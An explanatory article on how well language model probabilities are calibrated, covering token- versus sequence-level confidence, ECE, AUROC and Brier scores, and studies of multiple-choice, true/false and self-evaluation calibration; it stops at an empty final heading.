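# Token-level calibration of large language models and why it is stronger than sequence-level calibration

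## Calibration and how a language model assigns probabilities

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the forecast events happen. For example, a calibrated weather service sees rain on about 70% of the days to which it gave a 70% chance of rain. Large language models also produce probabilities, one for each token, or piece of text, that could come next, and researchers want to know whether these probabilities indicate how likely the model is to be right. The usual answer distinguishes two levels. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes models as well calibrated at the token level, for instance on the letter of a multiple-choice option, and poorly calibrated at the sequence level, where the probability belongs to a whole written answer. How far that contrast holds depends on which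 event each probability refers to.

### From tokens to strings

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly match whole words, while words in other languages are often split into smaller pieces. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The set of tokens a model can produce is its vocabulary.

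The network computes a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. These scores can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the softmax converts them to 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

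Temperature is a number that divides every score before the softmax. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. At 10, the four words' probabilities range from 0.27 to 0.23, and at 100 they are all about 0.25. Temperature changes how confident the distribution looks but never the order of the words, so the top choice stays the same.

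To write more than one token, the system picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and computes a new distribution. After "So long and thanks for all", the word "the" gets 0.77. The textbook stops there, but suppose "fish" then gets 0.90. The probability of the exact continuation "all the fish" is the product 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.90, or about 0.30. This is the chain rule of probability. For a prompt x and an answer y,

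p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for all the answer tokens before it. No factor exceeds 1, so the product can only shrink or stand still as the answer gets longer: twenty tokens at 0.9 apiece leave 0.12. Researchers therefore often use the length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which for "all the fish" is the cube root of 0.30, about 0.67. That makes long and short answers easier to compare, at the price that 0.67 is no longer the probability of any particular string.

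Developers train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is any later training on instructions, human preferences or rewards for correct answers, and it changes the model's probabilities as well as the style of its responses.

### Measuring calibration

The definition that most later work uses comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who were studying classifiers of images and documents. Each prediction carries a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 taken as the probability that the prediction is right. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

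P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of a population of predictions, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated by itself. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the definition also depends on the distribution of questions, so a model that is well calibrated on trivia may not be well calibrated on mathematics.

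Checking calibration requires knowing the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that confidence is the harder of the two to determine for a language model. It can come from token probabilities or from a statement such as "I am 80% sure", and a model can be well calibrated on one but not the other. Here, confidence refers to token probabilities unless the text mentions stated confidence.

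Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so researchers group predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and a point above it means underconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that the basic diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far below the diagonal may reflect only a handful of predictions.

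Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 100 of them at confidence 0.9 and 100 at 0.6. In the first group 80 answers are right, a gap of 0.10. In the second group 60 are right, a gap of zero. Each group holds half the predictions, so the ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05.

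ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If 70 of the answers at 0.6 in the example were right, that group would be underconfident by 0.10 and the other overconfident by 0.10, so the ECE with two bins would be 0.10. With all 200 answers in a single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.75, so the ECE would be 0. Guo and colleagues report ECE with 15 bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. It also computes ECE from each question's most likely option only, although its calibration charts include the probabilities of all the options. Small differences in ECE between papers may therefore mean very little.

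Calibration is separate from accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer image classifier (LeNet) with a 110-layer one (ResNet) on the same set of photographs. The deeper network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5% against 4.9% for the smaller one, because its confidence had risen further than its accuracy. Fitting a single temperature on held-out data cut the deeper network's ECE to 1.3% without changing its top choices. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) describes two classifiers with accuracies of 83.8% and 83.4%, of which the less accurate was clearly better calibrated.

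### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to double-check. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. *CALIBER* (2026) makes this objection to using ECE alone. The constant model lacks discrimination, the tendency of right answers to score higher than wrong ones.

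The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots true positives against false positives. As *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the original 200-question example, the 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones make 8,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 3,200 pairs, and the 4,000 ties count half, so the AUROC is 5,200 / 8,400, or 0.62.

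AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order doesn't change it. As *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes, a score can therefore discriminate well even when its numerical values are far too high or too low.

The Brier score, used in meteorology since 1950, reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. Assigning 0.5 to every answer gives a score of 0.25, which Kadavath and colleagues use as the chance level for two-way questions. The table compares four sets of confidences for the same 200 answers, 140 of which are right. Where a row has two values, the first applies to the group with 80 right answers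 and the second to the group with 60.

| Confidences | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.200 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.279 |

The constant 0.7 has a better ECE than the first row but does worse on the other two measures. The last row is extremely overconfident, yet it has the same AUROC as the rows above that use two values. The Brier score splits into a calibration part and what *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) calls refinement. In the first row, 0.005 comes from miscalibration (half the answers, times 0.10 squared), and 0.200 remains because neither group is all right or all wrong. Correcting 0.9 to 0.8 removes only the 0.005. For the constant model, the calibration part is zero and the remainder is 0.210,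 which is higher than in the first row because both groups get the same probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense prefer the Brier score to ECE in one respect, because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that no other probabilities have a better expected score than the true ones.

### What the probability is a probability of

All these measures compare a probability with whether an event happened. For an image classifier the event is obvious, because the classes form a fixed list and each picture has a label. Free text has no such list (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*), and researchers have checked language model probabilities against at least three different events.

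One way to read the probability a language model gives a token is as the chance that the token comes next in real text. We can test whether the model is calibrated in this sense by collecting all the places where it gave some token a probability of 0.3 and checking whether the token followed about 30% of the time. This test doesn't measure whether the text is true. If a tenth of the sentences that name Australia's capital wrongly said Sydney, a perfectly calibrated next-token predictor would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.1 there.

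Another event is that this exact string is the reference answer, the one in the test's answer key. The chain rule gives the probability of a string, so that probability corresponds to this event. Nakkiran and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of France?", to which a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If the key contains "Paris", only the first string matches, and the probability of the other two doesn't count toward a match.

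Most users care about the event that the answer is correct, and all three sentences about Paris belong to that event. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the probability that the final answer is right, given the question and the response, and explicitly distinguishes it from the probability of the sequence. The two differ partly because the same answer can be worded in several ways. The paper also points out that the tokens of a final answer can be highly probable because they follow from a faulty chain of reasoning. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes the general point that a language model supplies a distribution over language, and the outcome of interest must be defined separately.

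When a multiple-choice question is formatted so that the model answers with a single letter, such as "B", that letter is the next token, the whole string and the answer. The three events are therefore nearly the same, which is one reason Kadavath and colleagues expected calibration to be easier to achieve on such questions.

Much of the disagreement over "token-level" and "sequence-level" calibration comes from comparing probabilities of different events. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, the token-level score is the probability of a letter that picks one of several written answers, or of a "Yes" that approves one, so its event is that the answer is correct. The sequence-level score is the likelihood of the written string, so the two scores differ in event as well as in number of tokens. Ren and colleagues mainly use "Calibration-AUC", an AUROC, because some of their scores are not probabilities,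 which rules out ECE. This metric measures how well the scores rank answers, not whether answers scored 0.7 are correct 70% of the time.

Ma and colleagues seem to find the opposite. On mathematics problems, scores built from the full sequence had lower ECE than scores built from the answer tokens alone. But their sequence scores are averages of token probabilities over the reasoning and the answer, not the probability of the whole string, and they compare these averages with whether the answer is correct. The answer tokens also come after a page of working that may have almost determined them. Both findings can be true because the two teams use "sequence" and "token" for different quantities.

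## What it means for next-token probabilities to be calibrated

The most literal kind of token-level calibration is next-token calibration, where the event being predicted is that a given token comes next in real text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define it in *Full-ECE* as agreement between the model's distribution for each token and the distribution in the corpus.

Next-token calibration is tested on existing text. At each position, the model receives the true preceding tokens, including any it had given a low probability, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester then checks which token actually comes next. Every position therefore supplies a prediction with a known outcome, and a bad prediction at one position does not change the tokens the model receives at the next. When a model continues its own text, there is no true next token to compare with, so good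 next-token calibration does not guarantee anything about the text it generates.

### The top token and the whole distribution

ECE normally uses only the probability of the top choice. That suits an image classifier, which outputs only its top choice. A language model that samples from its distribution often outputs other tokens, and Liu and colleagues argue that the probabilities of those tokens matter too. Suppose a model regularly gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and in real text those tokens come next 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The top-token ECE is zero, although the other two probabilities are each off by 20 percentage points.

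One remedy is to compute a separate ECE for each token in the vocabulary and average the results (classwise ECE), but most tokens are too rare for this. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu and colleagues found that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared at most ten times. Their own metric, Full-ECE, sorts the probabilities of all tokens at all positions into shared bins, then compares each bin's average probability with the fraction of its entries that were the actual next token. When they varied the number of bins from 5 to 500, Full-ECE had a relative standard deviation of about 8% on two GPT models, against 41% and 45% for classwise ECE. Full-ECE also fell steadily over the training of the Baichuan-2 7B model, as expected if pre-training improves calibration.

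Pooling predictions for different tokens can hide errors that cancel. If "the" comes next in 40% of the cases where the model gave it a probability of 0.3, and "a" in only 20% of the cases where it got 0.3, a bin with equal numbers of both looks perfectly calibrated. A model with no such errors can still be nearly useless, like the one that gave every answer a confidence of 0.7. For example, it could ignore the context and give every token its overall frequency in the corpus.

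### Why pre-training should produce calibration

Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The argument from this loss to calibration has four premises:

1. Cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities equal the true frequencies.
2. If a model is consistently miscalibrated, a simple remapping of its probabilities would lower the loss.
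3. Training leaves few such easy gains.
4. The test text resembles the training text.

**True frequencies minimise the loss.** Suppose a token follows 60% of the time in some kind of context, and treat all other tokens as a single alternative. A probability of 0.7 then has an expected loss of

0.6 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.3) = 0.696 nats

where a nat is the unit of loss that goes with natural logarithms. A probability of 0.6 costs 0.673 nats, and no other value costs less. This makes cross-entropy a proper loss, like the Brier score. *Know When You're Wrong* gives the general version: *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) notes that cross-entropy equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, a measure of mismatch that is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

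No real model reaches this minimum, because it would have to predict the true frequency in every context. Short of the minimum, lowering a proper loss can make a model less calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. In its example, half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the two classes are equally common, so the right probability there is 0.5, but the best-fitting curve rises through that range. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss than the miscalibrated curve.

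**Remapping can improve any miscalibrated predictor.** Calibration requires a much weaker condition than reaching the global minimum of the loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its outputs would lower a strictly proper loss. If events given a probability of 0.7 happen 60% of the time, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the log loss on those predictions by an average of 0.023 nats. If they happen 70% of the time, 0.7 is already the best single probability for the group, so no replacement helps. In the logistic regression example, a remapping would lower the loss, but the remapped curve would no longer be S-shaped, so logistic regression can't produce it.

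Neural networks can't make arbitrary jumps in their outputs, and nobody expects them to be perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version that allows only smooth remappings. For squared loss it reads

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ largest possible saving ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

Smooth calibration error is related to ECE but needs no bins. It measures how strongly the prediction errors correlate with some smooth function of the predictions. If a predictor always gives 0.6 to an event that happens half the time, its error is 0.1, but the best remapping of its predictions lowers squared loss by only 0.01. The bound for cross-entropy has the same quadratic form, so a model's probabilities can be off by ten percentage points even when remapping them would lower its cross-entropy by only a few hundredths of a nat.

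These proofs cover yes/no outcomes. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for any number of classes and use it to extend the argument to whole answers grouped by meaning.

There is no general proof that training captures the easy reductions in loss. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a network could implement a smooth remapping of its predictions with a few extra layers. If that would noticeably lower the loss, developers could add the layers or train for longer, so a state-of-the-art model should have few such gains left. They prove a narrower result for training that finds the global minimum of the squared loss plus a complexity penalty. If a remapping adds at most one unit of complexity and each unit adds λ to the penalty, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. Whether ordinary training comes close to this minimum is an open question, and they call the connection to real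 networks heuristic.

The 110-layer image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested is a counterexample, because it was badly overconfident even though such networks are trained on a proper loss. Błasiok and colleagues attribute this to the size of the datasets. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so a remapping that would have lowered the loss on new images would not have lowered it on the training images. Language models are often trained on each piece of a huge corpus only once, which makes their loss on training text a good estimate of their loss on new text. The argument should therefore be less reliable for a model trained on a small dataset over many passes.

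Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, get by with a single easy gain. They take the set A of all responses to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and rescale so that everything sums to 1. At s = 1 the slope of the loss is

dL/ds = p̂(A) − p(A)

where p̂(A) is the model's total probability for the set and p(A) is the set's share of the training distribution. If these are 0.8 and 0.7, the slope is 0.1, and making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. A model at a minimum has a slope of zero, so the two totals must match. The resulting guarantee is weak, as Kalai and colleagues point out. It holds at one threshold, whereas ECE covers the whole range of probabilities, and a model that gives every response the same probability also satisfies it. They apply the argument to whole responses,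 but rescaling works the same way for single tokens.

**The test text resembles the training text.** Calibration depends on the distribution of questions, so the model must have no easy gains left on each test distribution separately. Nakkiran and colleagues find this plausible if the test distribution makes up a reasonable part of the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues give an example of a question that may fall outside it: "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" The usual riddle also compares a pound of feathers with a pound of something heavy, but if this wording is rare in the training data, some models may get it wrong.

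Rare text is a problem for calibration because it contributes little to the loss. If one token in a million comes from a certain kind of text, predicting a probability of 0.7 there when the correct value is 0.6 raises the average loss by about 0.00000002 nats. Training may well leave an error of that size uncorrected, or correct it only as a by-product of learning something more common.

### Calibrated and wrong

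Even if all four premises hold, the probabilities match the text, not the facts, as in the example of Sydney. When most texts repeat an error, a calibrated model gives the error a high probability. If 90% of the texts containing "The only man-made structure visible from space is the" continue with "Great Wall", the model gives "Great" a probability of 0.9. Kalai and colleagues list this under "garbage in, garbage out", since large corpora contain many factual errors and base models can reproduce them. But in an article about popular myths, the same words may continue differently, and a good model's probabilities would shift accordingly.

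A calibrated base model makes mistakes even when its training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on its error rate by comparing generation with telling valid statements from invalid ones. For facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, the bound is roughly the fraction that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The logic goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen.

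The two kinds of mistake have very different probabilities. A model that has no information about a birthday can be calibrated by spreading its probability over 365 dates, so whichever date it outputs has a very low probability. The Great Wall mistake has a high probability, so a reader who sees that probability can't detect the error from it.

### When the prompt states the odds

Some text determines the correct probabilities for its next word. If a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, the next word after "Tommy grabbed a marble the color" should be "red" with a probability of about 0.50. GPT-4o gave it 0.997. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested 12 models on about 200,000 such problems. The problems involved coloured objects, short stories (such as lightning striking one of 17 spruces and 99 cedars)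 and random draws from a range of numbers. The researchers asked the chat models for calibrated probabilities.

The table shows the average distance between the models' probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. For scale, with 51 items of one kind and 98 of the other, a model that puts all its probability on the larger group scores 0.48, and one that puts it all on the smaller group scores 0.93.

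| Method or chat model | Colours | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 on the larger group | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Random, fairly even probabilities | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Everything on the larger group | 0.47 | 0.44 |

No model beat the fixed rule of 0.7 on either set, and none even beat the random probabilities. The models usually put too much probability on one option, and irrelevant details affected which one. When a prompt named purple first and white second, GPT-4o-mini favoured purple for all 100 combinations of numbers. With 51 purple items and 98 white ones, it gave purple a probability of 0.998. When white came first, it tended to favour whichever colour was more numerous. Base models also did worse on the colour problems when one of the two numbers was much more common than the other in a large text corpus.

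This is weaker evidence against next-token calibration than it seems. Lovering and colleagues compare the probabilities with the odds in the prompt, while next-token calibration compares them with what people write, and someone writing a story about marbles doesn't have to pick the colour at random. The scores in the table also come from chat models, which have had post-training. The base models put only 0.30 to 0.54 of their probability on the two colours, too little for a meaningful comparison between the colours. Still, it is hard to believe that writers would choose purple every time just because they had mentioned it before white. Problems like these are probably rare in training data, and the argument from the loss is weakest for rare contexts.

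Newer models have the same difficulty when tested on their outputs instead of their probabilities. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for random numbers from 15 standard distributions. With 1,000 separate requests per distribution, ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15. The models did slightly better when they generated all 1,000 numbers in one response, with their earlier choices in context, but the median model passed only 7% of the tests.

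*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) set models 448 problems, drew 100 answers to each and used a lenient test that rejected only blatant mismatches. No model passed more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%, while the far smaller Qwen-3.5-2B passed 18%. Written reasoning helped somewhat. The order of the options also affects what models choose. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models asked to pick at random from "left, right, up, down, fire" favoured "up", but they favoured "left" and "right" when the list began with "up, down".

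Most of these systems have had post-training, and Abaskohi and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models were better at generating random numbers. The results are therefore better evidence about the models people use than about how pre-training affects next-token probabilities.

### Comparison with human guesses

Another way to test a model's distribution is to compare it with many people's guesses of the next word. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) used the Provo Corpus, in which about 40 people guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 English passages. The paper estimated each model's distribution over whole words by sampling from the model.

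The small base model GPT-2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02 when its top prediction was compared with the word the author actually wrote. This is direct evidence of good calibration for the top word. The result depended on leaving the probabilities unchanged, since the ECE rose to 0.35 at a temperature of 0.5. The much larger BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, had an ECE of 0.07.

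The models did much worse when compared with human guesses. Ilia and Aziz measured the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no words in common. GPT-2's average distance from the human guesses was 0.64 and BLOOM's was 0.61, while two halves of the human group were 0.42 apart. They had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones to bring it to the human level. GPT-2 did worst where many different words would have fitted.

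Ilia and Aziz conclude that ECE is unreliable for language models, partly because most of the models score better on it than people do. But people may be worse calibrated at this task. ECE measures how well a distribution predicts the author's word, and the distribution of human guesses had an ECE of 0.14. A model that copied that distribution exactly would be a worse-calibrated predictor of the text than GPT-2. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) likewise treats human guesses and model predictions as qualitatively different. The distances do show that a low ECE for the top word is not evidence that the model reproduces the range of words people would consider.

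*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) repeated the comparison with 3,085 short sentences, at least 100 human responses to each, and the Pythia family of base models. The best-fitting model, which had 2.8 billion parameters, gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that 75% of people chose. Larger models generally ranked the words more like people did, but models of every size gave the human choices too little probability.

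Jacobs and Grobol suggest that this is miscalibration, but their comparison groups words by the human share, whereas calibration groups them by the model's probability, so the two can disagree. For example, a model might be unable to distinguish words with a true chance of 0.75 from equally many words with a true chance of 0.25, and give them all 0.5. It would be perfectly calibrated, yet every word with a true chance of 0.75 would get too little probability. This effect can't explain the whole shortfall, because such a model would give too much to the less likely words, and Pythia mostly gave too little across the middle of the range as well. Some of its probability went to words that nobody had suggested, but even after Jacobs and Grobol rescaled the probabilities to cover only the human responses, most of those responses still got too little. Psycholinguists wrote the sentences for experiments,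 and they probably don't appear in Pythia's training data, so the mismatch may come from unfamiliar text as well as from the difference between guessing a word and writing one.

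## Calibration on multiple-choice and true/false questions

When the next token is the letter that marks an answer, a model's probability for that token is also its confidence in the answer, so researchers can check that confidence against the correct answers. Most of the evidence that base models are well calibrated in this setting goes back to Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. In 2022 they tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, trained on 850 billion tokens of text, about a tenth of it code. Post-trained versions were much less well calibrated. The results below are for the base models unless otherwise noted.

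The questions came from published tests. BIG Bench is a large collection of tasks by many research groups, and the team used all of its multiple-choice tasks. MMLU has exam-style questions from 57 subjects, with four options each. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning.

### Lettered options

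In the format that worked best, a question about Australia's capital would look like this:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Choices:
 (A) Sydney
 (B) Canberra
 (C) Melbourne
Answer:
```

If option B is Canberra, the model's probability for answering "B" is its confidence in Canberra. The calibration charts by Kadavath and colleagues cover all the options, so they also show whether low probabilities are accurate, for instance whether options given 5% are right about 5% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) covers only the top option for each question, which makes it larger than it would be with all the options.

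The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench as a whole and on the other four tests. The result for LogiQA is especially informative because its questions were difficult for the models, so good calibration required low confidence. The 52-billion-parameter model was also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, where a model that has learned a popular misconception could be confidently wrong.

Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It was typically good without example questions in the prompt, and better when the prompt included five other questions from the same task with their correct answers. Accuracy also rose with size, but Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks.

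A calibration chart that combines all BIG Bench tasks can hide errors on individual tasks, because overconfidence on one task can cancel underconfidence on another. The paper's appendix shows several tasks with many questions and fairly poor calibration. The good overall result therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on any particular kind of question.

### Why the format matters

By default, BIG Bench lists the options without letters, and the model has to write out its choice in full. Calibration was worse in this format than with lettered options, although the questions and options were the same. This shows that giving each answer a short label improves calibration.

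Kadavath and colleagues consider it even more important that the prompt includes the options. Without them, the model splits probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". With lettered options, all of that probability can go to one letter. The BIG Bench comparison did not test this argument, because it displayed the options in both formats.

Even when the options are letters, a model can put some probability on other tokens. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) measured how much probability went to the four letters under four prompts, each with three worked examples. With the prompt used for the main results, which opens with detailed instructions, base models put an average of 0.24 of their probability on the letters, while post-trained models put 0.99. A plainer prompt that ended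 in "The correct answer is" raised the base models' share to 0.59.

The usual remedy is to divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. If "B" gets 0.18 and the other three letters get 0.06 between them, the confidence in B becomes 0.18 / 0.24, or 0.75. Müller and colleagues show an example in which this step greatly improved the calibration of a Mistral base model. They conclude that the raw probabilities mostly reflect how well the model has understood that it should answer with a letter. In this setting, "well calibrated" usually means that the letters' probabilities are right relative to one another, ignoring the probability given to all other tokens.

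The tester must also pick the right token. In *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024) tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B on about 10,000 yes/no questions. The model's vocabulary has one token for "Yes" at the start of a word and another for "Yes" anywhere in a word. They describe choosing between such tokens as a delicate step that can change the results significantly. The raw probabilities of this post-trained model needed recalibration.

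### None of the above

A model can answer a lettered question just by comparing the listed options. To test whether their models could also judge each option on its own, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of every question with "none of the above". In the question about Australia, this would replace Melbourne, and Canberra would still be the right answer. If Canberra had been last, "none of the above" would become correct, and the model would have to reject both Sydney and Melbourne to choose it. The change doesn't work for some questions, but the team judged that it made sense for the vast majority of MMLU.

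Replacing option D with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU and made calibration for that option much worse. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and giving it five or even 20 worked examples did not solve the problem. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, "none of the above" would be correct in about five of the 20 examples, so the prompt would have clearly shown that it was often right.

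Good calibration on ordinary multiple-choice questions is thus mainly evidence that a model can compare the listed answers well. A model that rates Canberra three times as likely as Sydney, and Melbourne as impossible, can assign them probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. It doesn't have to estimate the chance that every listed answer is wrong, because one of them is always correct. It does have to estimate that chance when "none of the above" is an option, and the estimates in this experiment were poor.

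The wording may also be part of the cause. If "none of the above" is seldom the right answer in the exams in training data, giving it a low probability would be good next-token prediction. But the 20 worked examples should have at least partly corrected that.

### True or false

Another way to test single judgements is to present one answer at a time. The prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, then offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability the model assigns to "True" is called P(True). Kadavath and colleagues made two such items from each multiple-choice question, one with the right answer and one with a randomly chosen wrong option.

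On BIG Bench, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except when P(True) was near 0 or 1, where it was overconfident. For example, fewer than 98% of answers with a P(True) of 0.98 were correct. Calibration again improved with model size. The models could therefore judge single answers much better than the experiment with "none of the above" suggests, at least when people had written the answers.

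Exactly half of the proposed answers in this test were correct, and the result may not carry over to other proportions. Suppose answers with a P(True) of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, so there are four right answers for every wrong one. Checking all four options of each question, instead of the right one and one wrong one, triples the number of wrong answers. If the additional wrong answers get similar scores, the group now has four right answers for every three wrong ones, so only 57% are correct and a P(True) of 0.8 is far too high.

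### The model's own answers

Kadavath and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model can evaluate its own answers. They had models answer open questions at a temperature of 1, then put each answer into the true/false prompt. The tasks were trivia (TriviaQA), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), arithmetic, school mathematics problems with written solutions (GSM8k), and two sets of programming problems.

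This was harder than judging answers written by people. The paper's "zero-shot" results used a fixed prompt with six general examples, none from the task. With that prompt, the largest model's P(True) was noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but poorly calibrated. Typical values were close to 0.5, and almost all the arithmetic answers scored above 0.5.

A likely reason is that a model already rates its own answers as plausible, so its wrong answers tend to be hard for it to tell from right ones. A test that paired different models supports this explanation, because models of every size were better at separating right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written the answers.

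Two changes to the prompt helped. The first was adding 20 examples from the same task, each with a proposed answer and the correct verdict. P(True) then became reasonably well calibrated, while its AUROC changed much less. We would expect this if the examples mainly show how often answers in the task are right. If a model solves only a tenth of the problems, about two of the 20 verdicts will be "True", and the model can lower all its scores without changing their order.

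The second change was to list five of the model's own answers before asking about one of them. For "Who was the third president of the United States?", the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and three other names once each. Listing the answers improved results significantly on tasks with short answers, but less on mathematics and programming, where answers are long. On the two tasks that the paper presents in detail, LAMBADA and a programming test, combining both changes gave the best Brier scores.

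The calibration charts for small models are easy to misread. These models got nearly everything wrong on GSM8k, arithmetic and programming, so they could achieve good calibration and a low Brier score by giving every answer a P(True) close to zero. Like the constant forecast of 0.7, such uniform scores don't help identify the few right answers.

### Predicting success before answering

In the same study, Kadavath and colleagues tried to predict whether a model knows an answer before it has proposed one. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". It comes from a new output they added to the network, whereas the others come from the model's existing token probabilities. They trained the whole model to predict the share of its own answers that would be right. For each question they drew 30 answers, so if 20 were right, the target was two thirds.

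After training on trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.864. It transferred poorly to other tasks. On LAMBADA, the scores were far too low for all questions and the AUROC was 0.606. On arithmetic, the ranking was excellent, with an AUROC of 0.928, but the Brier score was a mediocre 0.194. Adding arithmetic and the other tasks to the training data lowered the arithmetic Brier score to 0.042, so the main problem had been the scores' numerical values. On GSM8k, which remained outside the training data, the broader training moved P(IK) from mostly too low to too high.

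P(IK) did rise when the prompt included relevant information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model gave an 18% probability that it could answer correctly. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the figure to 78%.

### Preferences for letters and positions

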